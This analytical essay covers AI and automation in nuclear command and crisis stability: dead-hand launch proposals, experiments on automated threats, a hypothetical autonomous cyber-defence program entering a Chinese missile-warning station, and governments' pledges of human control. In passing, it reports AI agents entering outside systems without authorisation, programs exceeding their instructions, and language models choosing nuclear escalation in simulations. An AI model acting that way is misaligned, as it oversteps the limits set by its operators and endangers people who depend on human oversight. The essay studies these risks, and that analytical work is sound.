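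An example with invented numbers shows how much a machine could add to deterrence. Suppose a state would gain 1 if it seized a territory without a nuclear response, and lose 4 if its rival responded with nuclear weapons. It will go ahead if it thinks the chance of a nuclear response is below 20 per cent. It will therefore go ahead if it thinks human leaders would respond only 10 per cent of the time, but not if it is sure that a machine is switched on and would fire 90 per cent of the time.

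A machine can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes it is on. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, recalls the scene in the film *Dr. Strangelove* in which the president's adviser tells the Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret. The Soviet Union later kept Perimeter secret for years, and so gave up its deterrent value.

Schelling adds that the rival must understand what would set off the response and must be able to control its own forces. A pilot who strays over the line, or a local commander who ignores his orders, could trigger a launch that his government was trying to avoid. The method is also much less attractive if both sides use it, because then neither may have a last clear chance to stop.

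### Three experiments on a threat to Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested how people react to such a threat. They asked members of the British public and Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. (The figures come from the preprint; the journal version appeared online in January 2026.)

Participants first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. In one form of this threat, people kept control of the launch. In the other, Putin had announced that an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. In both cases,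 participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order. In the automated case, they also read that the system was on. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support attacking anyway.

The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 adults, about half of whom read each form of the explicit threat. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder wording. The researchers cut a line saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who each read both forms in random order.

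| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | up 12.3 points | up | no clear change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | down | no clear change | down |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | up over 13 points | up | no clear change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read that Putin would decide. Among the MPs, average opposition rose from 2.8 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. That change is small, but when Schwartz and Horowitz counted who would support an attack, support was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat, equivalent to about ten of the 117 MPs.

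The MPs thought the two threats about equally likely to end in nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the machine would be new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred a limited loss to a small chance of catastrophe. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from an unprecedented machine than from an ordinary threat.

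Neither explanation has direct evidence behind it. The first requires the MPs to dislike uncertainty itself, because if two threats each have a 39 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear strike, the expected harm is the same however confident one is in the figure. Many people do dislike uncertainty, and the first public experiment gives this explanation some indirect support. In that experiment, the higher estimated chance of nuclear use accounted for only a little over a quarter of the link between automation and unwillingness to defy the threat, so something else about the machine seems to have deterred people too.

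Chance is a third possible explanation. The second and third experiments used the same wording but had opposite results on the two main questions. The public found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly less willing to defy it. The MPs were less willing to defy it but did not find it more believable. The sample of MPs was small, and ten people are too few to support a strong conclusion.

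The results on accidents also make it less clear that automation strengthens a threat. A threat deters by making defiance riskier than compliance. In the first experiment, automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO attacked, and by about 13 points if NATO did not attack but Russia fired by mistake. If participants treated the two questions alike, automation made backing down more dangerous by about as much as it did attacking, so it gave them no stronger reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could still push a target to back down, since brinkmanship is meant to make escalation seem possible. That would make sense if backing down persuaded Putin to switch the machine off, but the scenario contained no such offer.

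The claims made for the study have become somewhat stronger than these results. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers called automated threats "potentially more credible" and limited the finding to certain circumstances. The reworded abstract in National Affairs' *Credible threats* omits "potentially". In an article for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, they grouped MPs with the public and wrote that automation made the threats more credible. That was true of the public but not clearly of the MPs, who are closer to the people who would have to decide. In the preprint, they concluded from the MPs' answers that the incentives to automate are somewhat limited.

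The experiments also assumed away the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the rival that the machine is on. Participants learned this from their own intelligence agencies, whereas a real government would have to infer it from speeches and scraps of evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt on this point could weaken the threat and leave it for later research. The study is decent evidence that automation can frighten people who are certain it is in use. However, it covered only one country's reaction to one imagined crisis, and respondents did not have to live with the consequences of their answers.

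### The argument over an American dead hand

The best-known public proposal to automate launch is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin. They thought time to respond to an attack was already short, and feared that new weapons could soon make it impossible for a president to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order in time. They warned that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, and that low-flying cruise missiles might avoid detection for most of their flight.

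They considered four options. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they admitted was contrary to American values. It could put nuclear missiles close to its rivals' borders, so that its rivals also had very little time to respond and might agree to negotiate. Or it could build a system in which the president chose responses in advance, and AI detected the attack, chose the appropriate response and directed the forces.

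Unlike Perimeter, this system would decide how to respond from its own assessment of the incoming weapons, so it could fire before anything had exploded. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI had failed many times, and that a machine which had learned the board game Go by playing it repeatedly could not learn nuclear war the same way. They also said that their main concern was the loss of time, not which option Washington chose.

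O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed their claim that the time had shrunk. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning, although its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo could threaten a port but not STRATCOM's headquarters in inland Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington were a real danger, but had been for decades. He thought Russia had built the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

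O'Brien thought AI that quickly connected pieces of intelligence would be invaluable. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a port known for storing nuclear warheads, and then of the same ship unloading in Cuba, but nobody connected them until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. He objected to letting AI decide on a launch because, unlike in Go, where the positions of the pieces are never in doubt, an enemy would feed it false data before a war and destroy its sensors during one.

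Horowitz objected, in an interview with Field, that American second-strike capability makes some loss of warning time tolerable. Field notes Lowther and McGiffin's answer that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one. That is true, but an automated launch would not prevent the first strike either, because missiles already on their way would still arrive.

The critics' case is stronger. The cruise missiles that worried Lowther and McGiffin most are hard to detect, and a faster computer cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has found. A machine that waited for explosions might help against such missiles, but Lowther and McGiffin wanted one that could act sooner. O'Brien also listed much simpler ways to keep a president in command, including more mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for Air Force One, and a "letter of last resort", a sealed instruction that a submarine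 commander opens if his government has been destroyed.

Schelling's argument about commitment doesn't help their case much either. He would class an American response to a nuclear attack on American cities with the defence of California, as a threat that people already believe. A rival might doubt that the United States could still respond, but submarines that survive the attack remove that doubt without any automation. A government gains most from committing itself in advance when it threatens something it would obviously rather not do, such as starting a nuclear war over Estonia. In War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that automation could therefore help an aggressor deter others from helping his victim.

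Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject about five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, also in War on the Rocks. Under their proposal, a newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and show the president which of these responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the switch, hoping to encourage restraint.

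This closely resembles Schelling's burned bridge, except that the president can apparently undo it by turning the switch back. A rival might reasonably expect the president to do so once the danger became real, in which case the announcement would add little to an ordinary threat. Removing the switch would make the threat more convincing but would also remove the only way to correct a mistake.

As a safeguard, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before a warning went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed. If three algorithms each raised a false alarm one time in a hundred, and their errors were unrelated, all three would raise one together only one time in a million. But their errors would be closely related if they shared the same sensors or were trained on the same simulated attacks. Given the test data that caused the false alarm of November 1979,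 three well-designed algorithms might all have agreed that an attack was under way.

### Reasons to bluff

A state can get some of the benefit of an automated launch system without building one. In the earlier example, the state that wants the territory thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear response if people decide and a 90 per cent chance if a machine does. If it believes there is even a one in eight chance that the machine is on, it will put the overall risk at 20 per cent (⅛ × 0.9 + ⅞ × 0.1 = 0.2). A few hints might be enough to create that belief, and satellites cannot show that the machine does not exist.

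Soviet leaders tried something like this in 1959. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling remarked that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington. Schelling granted that such performances can impress people, but he thought a government spending 50 billion dollars a year on defence should have something better to rely on.

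A bluff of this kind can also bind the person who makes it. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". Schelling did not know whether Kennedy meant it. He argued that officials would probably have treated the statement as policy even if it was pure rhetoric, so that making it somewhat raised the chance of a single explosion leading to all-out war. If a leader hints at automatic retaliation, his officers may similarly begin to prepare for it.

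A state can keep its rival afraid of its machines without dropping any hints, simply by declining to reassure it. If the state proved that people controlled every launch, its rival would learn that somebody could still be frightened or talked out of firing. A government that depends on threats it would rather not carry out would weaken those threats by giving that proof, even if its system is perfectly safe and it has promised in general terms to keep humans in charge.

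Being feared also has drawbacks. In the first experiment, people who read an explicit nuclear threat saw Russia as more dangerous, became more willing to raise defence spending significantly, and were less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not clearly add to any of these effects. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a threat may bring benefits at once, while the other side needs years to turn a bigger budget into weapons. A leader in a crisis may not worry much about the later buildup.

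The more immediate danger is that the rival's warning officers also hear the threat, which makes them more likely to believe the next false alarm. The threat may therefore make a deliberate attack on the state less likely while raising the risk of a mistaken one.

A state may also be unable to take the threat back when it needs to. If a government spent years hinting that it had a machine that fires by itself, then announced during a crisis that officers still made every launch decision, its rival would have to guess which claim to believe.

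## Telling an accident from an attack when a machine acted

A machine can do something alarming to a rival before the government that operates it knows. Suppose that during a standoff over Taiwan, technicians in China stop receiving data from a ground station that relays satellite warnings of missile launches. They find foreign software in the station's network and trace it to servers that the American military uses. The software belongs to an autonomous cyber-defence program that the Americans built to remove intruders from American computers. The program followed a trail of connections into the station and shut the station down. Nobody in Washington has noticed yet, and Chinese leaders have to decide whether the United States is blinding them before an attack.

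The incident is invented, but specialists worry about something like it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University thinks a cyberattack on a satellite or ground station could compromise a nuclear command system. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, adds that such systems may be widely spread out and include many parts with civilian uses. A program could therefore reach one of these systems without being aimed at it.

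### Four explanations

An American commander may have ordered the attack. The program may have malfunctioned, perhaps by mistaking the station's address for the intruder's. It may have worked well but exceeded its instructions. Or a third party, such as another government, may have taken control of it.

| Explanation | What Chinese technicians might find | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| An American order | Other warning sites fail at the same moment while American forces move | The order itself |
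| A malfunction | The damage makes no military sense, or the program hit American computers too | The program's error records |
| Exceeded instructions | The program chased an intruder through several networks before reaching the station | Its instructions and a log of its actions |
| A takeover | Commands came from servers in a third country | Records of who had access to the program |

Nearly everything in the last column is on American computers, and Washington would be very reluctant to hand it over. The technicians would have most trouble telling whether the program was ordered to make the attack or exceeded its instructions, because a program leaves much the same traces when it skilfully attacks the wrong target as when it attacks the right one.

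An example with invented numbers shows how little the evidence might help. Suppose the leaders first think the four explanations equally likely, then learn that the software disabled only the warning data. They judge the chance of seeing this to be 50 per cent after an order, 5 per cent after a malfunction, 40 per cent if the program exceeded its instructions and 30 per cent after a takeover. The chance that there was an order is then 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.30), or 40 per cent. The chance of a malfunction falls from 25 to 4 per cent, but the chance that the program exceeded its instructions is 32 per cent and the chance of a takeover is 24 per cent.

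A person's unauthorised action can also be hard to tell from an ordered attack. In October 1962 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without authorisation from Moscow, and according to *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), this nearly led to American strikes on air-defence sites on the island. Moscow could ask its officers why they had fired, but if the program ran on a neural network, American engineers might have no way to find out why it had acted.

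Few Chinese officials would start by treating the four possibilities as equally likely. Jiang describes a long-standing concern about the American "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to disable an enemy's missiles before they fire, partly by cutting off their command systems. In October 2025 China's security ministry said it had evidence of years of American cyberattacks on the centre that keeps the country's official time. Washington has made similar accusations against China. Each government already believes that the other breaks into its networks on purpose, so its natural first guess is that the other side ordered the act. Jiang also reports Beijing's view that the unilateralism of certain countries, rather than the technology, makes the danger worse, and an official who holds this view will look for a policy behind the incident.

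In 2026, agents belonging to AI developers, acting by themselves, entered outside computer systems without authorisation. These cases make it easier to believe that a military program exceeded its instructions, although nobody outside the armed forces knows how often their programs do so. They equally help a government that falsely claims that an attack was an accident.

### How long the victim has

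American and Chinese experts warned that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, The Straits Times reported in September 2026. That is the worst case. Shanahan points out that leaders may have minutes to decide on nuclear use under launch on warning, but days or weeks in other situations. Disabling a ground station does not destroy any missiles, so if nothing else happens, the Chinese leaders can wait while their technicians work.

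They lose that time if another sensor then reports a launch. They can no longer use the station to check the report, and losing the station has already made them expect an attack.

Automated replies could also use up the time needed to tell an accident from an attack. Jiang imagines one country's defensive AI responding to suspicious activity, and the other country taking the response for an attack and retaliating before anyone understands what happened. Such a fast, unplanned exchange is sometimes called a "flash war", a term that appears in *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

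The Americans would also need time to learn that their program was in the Chinese station, and then to find out whether it had malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under someone else's control. If Beijing telephoned in the first hour, Washington could honestly say only that it did not know, which would sound evasive to a government that suspected an attack.

Xiao Qian, a Chinese security scholar, thinks uncertainty about whether a machine's action was an accident or an attack could itself destabilise a crisis. She warns in the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

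### An excuse or a way out

Blaming the machine could help both governments avoid a war. Washington could apologise without admitting aggression, and China's leaders could tell their public that no American had ordered the attack. Those leaders might accept the explanation even if they only half believed it, because the alternative would be to retaliate.

But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. It might even plan this excuse in advance and use small "malfunctions" to see how its rival reacts. Jiang similarly worries that, in a crisis, a state could probe its rival with jamming and other attacks that do no lasting damage to satellites, because it is hard to prove who was responsible.

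Washington could make the claim more believable by taking steps that a real attacker would want to avoid. It could shut down every copy of the program, tell the Chinese how to remove it from the station, and keep its own forces where they were. An attacker that needed the station out of action would undermine its own aim by helping to repair it. These steps would not prove the claim, because an attacker might already have learned what it wanted. Helping the Chinese remove the program would also reveal something about how American cyber weapons work.

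Chinese leaders might believe the explanation and still be angry, as Brezhnev was about the NORAD false alarm in 1979. People chose to run a program able to enter a nuclear warning network, and China could reasonably hold them responsible.

The best evidence that machines can help de-escalate a crisis comes from drones. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents also differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg designed a wargame that varied only whether the aircraft had a crew.

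His 28 participants, all with military experience, formed seven teams of American planners. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the shooting down of an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft by a fictional country, Katunia, over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

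All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. Lin-Greenberg relied mainly on what the players said because there were so few teams, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams in favour of strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35.

The players' conversations help explain the result. One member of a drone team joked about sending Katunia a bill, while a colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But the drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force.

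He also gave 158 American officers a similar story and five possible responses, from doing nothing to launching an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot was captured or rescued rather than killed, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

In all of these cases, though, somebody attacked the machine, whereas in the Taiwan incident the machine does the attacking. Some of the restraint might carry over, since nobody dies when a ground station goes offline and there would be less anger than after a killing. But one player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", and no government would say that about its missile warning. The participants were also planning a response to a weaker country's attack on one aircraft, in a scenario with no nuclear weapons and no enemy team to respond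 to them.

Forgiveness may also make incidents more common. Lin-Greenberg reports that another wargame supported the idea that leaders will shoot down a rival's drones more readily if they expect little retaliation. Similarly, a government that expects its rival to excuse the acts of machines may take less care over where it sends them. Lin-Greenberg later wrote that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. The added options short of war also give leaders more ways to begin escalating.

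### Signals that a machine may miss

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study of conventional crises. In their wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve.

That second result makes "the machine did it" a weaker excuse. If a government gives its forces more autonomy to frighten a rival, an accident that follows is partly the result of its own threat. The rival may also struggle to tell whether the government has lost control or is carrying out its threat.

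Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They present this as an implication for deterrence, not something their game measured, but a decision by one of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams shows how it could happen. The team chose to fly a show-of-force mission near the contested region instead of bombing the missile site, which the players considered "a good way to do something but refuse to escalate". A Katunian officer who had expected bombs might well understand the restraint, but air-defence software trained to recognise attacks might detect only hostile aircraft near the border.

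In the Taiwan incident, the Americans might withdraw their program as soon as they found it, as a sign of good faith. Chinese security software could classify the sudden disconnection as an intruder trying to hide the evidence. A person might make the same mistake but could also take a telephone call about it. This helps only if people are still involved when the signal arrives, and fast automated replies make that less likely.

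Researchers have also had language models play the leaders in simulated crises. Jiang cites a King's College London study in which, by his account, advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the crises. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, also describes escalation by such models, but calls the evidence preliminary. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, and answered the title's question with "We Don't Know". The escalation might come from thrillers and strategy papers in the models' training data, or from how the researchers set up the game. Either way, the simulations cannot show what a government would do, because a model has no country to lose and no generals or voters to answer to. They also do not show how an officer would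 use a model's advice, but they are a good reason not to let a language model decide how to answer an intrusion.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026 the American think tank Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of proposals that directly address this kind of incident. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, gives an American view, and Jiang gives a Chinese one. Sisson and Jiang have both taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

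Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or on strategically important infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, she reasons that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

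Jiang proposes red lines against an AI that decides on nuclear use by itself or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents, neither of which the newspaper attributes to Sisson.

Sisson and Jiang agree that no machine should start an attack on nuclear command by itself. They seem to differ over attacks that people order. Sisson's rule would still allow a cyberattack on Chinese NC3 if an American general ordered it. Jiang's red line in September also concerned autonomous attacks, but in May he had suggested that the two governments explore a commitment not to attack each other's AI systems within NC3 at all. That commitment would cover data poisoning (feeding a system false data to corrupt it) as well as ordinary cyberattacks.

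This difference fits the two countries' interests. The United States has pursued a strategy of disabling missiles before launch, and a full ban would restrict it. China has fewer nuclear weapons and more reason to fear losing the ability to retaliate. Jiang's broader rule would be better for stability, since it is frightening when a warning system stops working, whether a person or a machine gave the order. But it would be harder to agree on, because commanders would have to give up an option they may want in a war.

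Neither rule would settle the Taiwan incident without a clearer definition of when a human has started an attack. An American officer switched the program on, perhaps weeks earlier, with general permission to pursue intruders. If that counts as human authority, Sisson's rule would allow much of what it is meant to prevent. If a person must approve each entry into a foreign network, the program would have had to wait, and the incident might never have happened. But waiting for approval slows the response, and defenders want automation so they can keep up with fast attacks.

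Jiang is therefore right to ask for a shared definition, but the dialogue's history suggests that agreeing on one will be difficult. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each could understand what the other meant. They had not finished a common glossary by October 2025, and Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the American terms did not include "meaningful human control."

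A ban on machine-started attacks could also make the remaining incidents look more suspicious. If, using the earlier numbers, the ban prevented three-quarters of the malfunctions and cases of exceeded instructions but none of the orders or takeovers, incidents like this one would become about 27 per cent rarer, but the chance that any one of them was ordered would rise from 40 to about 55 per cent. The ban would still be worth having because it prevents accidents. But a government that broke it by accident would find it harder to persuade its rival that it hadn't meant to, and would have to admit a violation to explain itself.

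Jiang's hotline is meant to let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, since it would often be the only true one in the first hour. It would be easier to believe if both sides had agreed beforehand that it was an acceptable answer. But a caller can lie, and the record of the existing military hotline gives some reason to doubt that anyone would answer quickly.

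In May, Jiang also proposed procedures for emergencies involving uncrewed equipment and space assets, possibly modelled on the accident investigations of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. After an airliner crashes, investigators from several countries can examine the flight recorder together, but their work takes months and is meant to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The victim of a cyberattack would want to know within hours whom to blame, and the closest equivalent to a flight recorder would be a secret log on its rival's computers. Joint investigation might still help after a small peacetime incident, because the two governments could learn what an accident looks like.

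In May he also proposed gradually banning uncrewed vehicles from carrying nuclear weapons, starting in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Under such a ban, the commander of a naval base would have much less to fear from an uncrewed submarine that wandered towards the base. But the commander would have to trust that the ban was being followed, because he could not look inside the submarine.

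Not every Chinese specialist agrees with Jiang. Sun Chenghao, whose essay appears in the same collection as Xiao's, thinks the two governments should deepen the principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks, because nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness soon. He also calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic. Xiao's view is closer to Jiang's. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao welcomed Sisson's earlier proposal for a hierarchy of AI risks and asked for red lines that both countries would recognise.

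Neither government had publicly endorsed the September proposals when The Straits Times reported on them. Members of the dialogue had agreed that people should control nuclear launch decisions, and Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in November 2024 (Brookings 2025). The precedent is encouraging, but it does not show that the dialogue persuaded them. The principle was also easier to accept than the September proposals, because it did not require either country to give up a cyberattack it might want to make.

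## What promises of human control can and cannot show

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 statement is one of several promises that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet that the American nonprofit Arms Control Association last reviewed in July 2026, lists such promises from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. It lists none from Israel or North Korea. The promises sound alike but differ in what people are supposed to control.

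| Date | Who promised | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "our nuclear weapons", under "human political control" |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems" |
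| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| May 2026 | United States | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |
| 2026 | Russia | "the field of nuclear weapons", where human judgment plays "a decisive role" |

The August 2022 promise is the broadest. The three allies made it in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement" in "informing" a decision, so the promise covers warning and advice, which the 2024 statement leaves out.

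In February 2026, Lora Saalman of SIPRI was unsure whether the American policy was still in force after the Biden administration. In May the Trump administration told the next NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases". But its statement dropped the words "all actions critical to". The old wording required a person to take part in every critical step, whereas one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. The administration may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

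In comments to the UN on military AI, Russia called human control of weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but it opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law has no clear definition of the term. It rejected "predictability" and "explainability" for the same reason. Pakistan supports human control of decisions on nuclear use and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

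Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep them under human control. North Korea has come close to promising the opposite. A law it passed in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or an officer would do so on orders given in advance.

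### Voting against a principle they accept

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command for the first time. In the non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urged the nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI would never initiate a decision on nuclear use by itself, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they carry them out.

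The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though its preamble cites their own promise. Pakistan abstained even though it had urged the same principle on others.

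The American delegation explained its position most fully when discussing a companion resolution on military AI in general. It had supported an earlier version in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the delegation feared "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that the Americans called deciding the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The objection is to who makes the rules, and it would apply equally to the nuclear text.

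Opponents of the nuclear resolution had other reasons to dislike it. It covers the whole command system, not just the launch decision, it presents human control as a stopgap until disarmament, and it asks governments to explain how they put their promises into practice. A government with no intention of automating a launch could have voted no for any of these reasons. The votes are therefore poor evidence about any country's machines, but better evidence that the nuclear-armed states do not want other countries to define or supervise their promises.

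RSIS sees the resolution as a platform for further talks, and the Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. Talks will be less useful if nuclear-armed states stay away. In early December 2026, 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to remain fully under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

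### Trump and Xi

At the White House in September 2026, Xi said China and the United States should ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control". DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

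The Chinese account differs in that it mentions neither weapons nor Trump's agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is a proposal about AI in general, and Xi had used almost the same words in September, so it looks more like a standard Chinese phrase than the result of a negotiation.

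The two accounts do not contradict each other, and Bessent may have described the conversation correctly. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. If the two governments later disagreed about what they had promised, they would have only an American television interview and a Chinese news report to consult. The 2024 statement is a much more reliable record because both governments endorse the same sentence.

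Bessent also moved between three different promises. He began with "any military decisions", then said "major military actions", and finished with the rule that no major operation should start without a person. The last would presumably let a machine manage an operation once a person had started it. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained what counts as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. A nuclear launch surely counts, but shutting down a satellite ground station might not, even though it could make a launch more likely.

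### What the words leave open

The Pentagon's 2012 definition, written with ordinary weapons in mind, puts a person "in the loop" if the weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the machine but does not have to approve what it does. The definition is hard to apply to a warning centre because a satellite that reports a launch is not selecting a target.

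Under the 2024 statement, software could supply both the warning and the recommended response, and a president could approve the launch in twenty seconds. This arrangement might also satisfy the broader 2022 promise if an officer glanced at the warning before passing it on, because nobody has specified how much human "involvement" is enough.

None of the promises gives the person a minimum time to decide or a right to evidence that the software has not processed. Time and separate evidence helped the American officers who dismissed the false alarm of 1979. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules about which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

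The promises also do not specify which person decides. A junior officer in the Perimeter bunker would have been a human in control of a decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement does not rule out that arrangement. Britain's phrase "human political control" seems to rule it out, and Russia's reference to its "highest military and political leadership" points the same way.

Translation also makes these promises harder to interpret. The Russian word *kontrol'* looks like "control" but usually means checking or supervising, while the usual word for directing a machine or an army is *upravlenie*. A promise of human *kontrol'* could therefore mean that someone watches the system and may intervene, which Americans would call being on the loop. The Arms Control Association quotes the Russian documents in unofficial machine translations, which are not much help in deciding which meaning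 was intended. Even in English, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about how governments define "human control", "meaningful human control" and being in or on the loop.

### When a promise should change a rival's mind

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when neither side gains from a lie. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and one signals that she will pull over to the left, the other can believe her, since she doesn't want a collision either. Two governments that both fear an accidental war are partly in this position. But a government that had automated its launch decisions might also want to keep its rival calm, and it would make the same promise of human control as an honest government.

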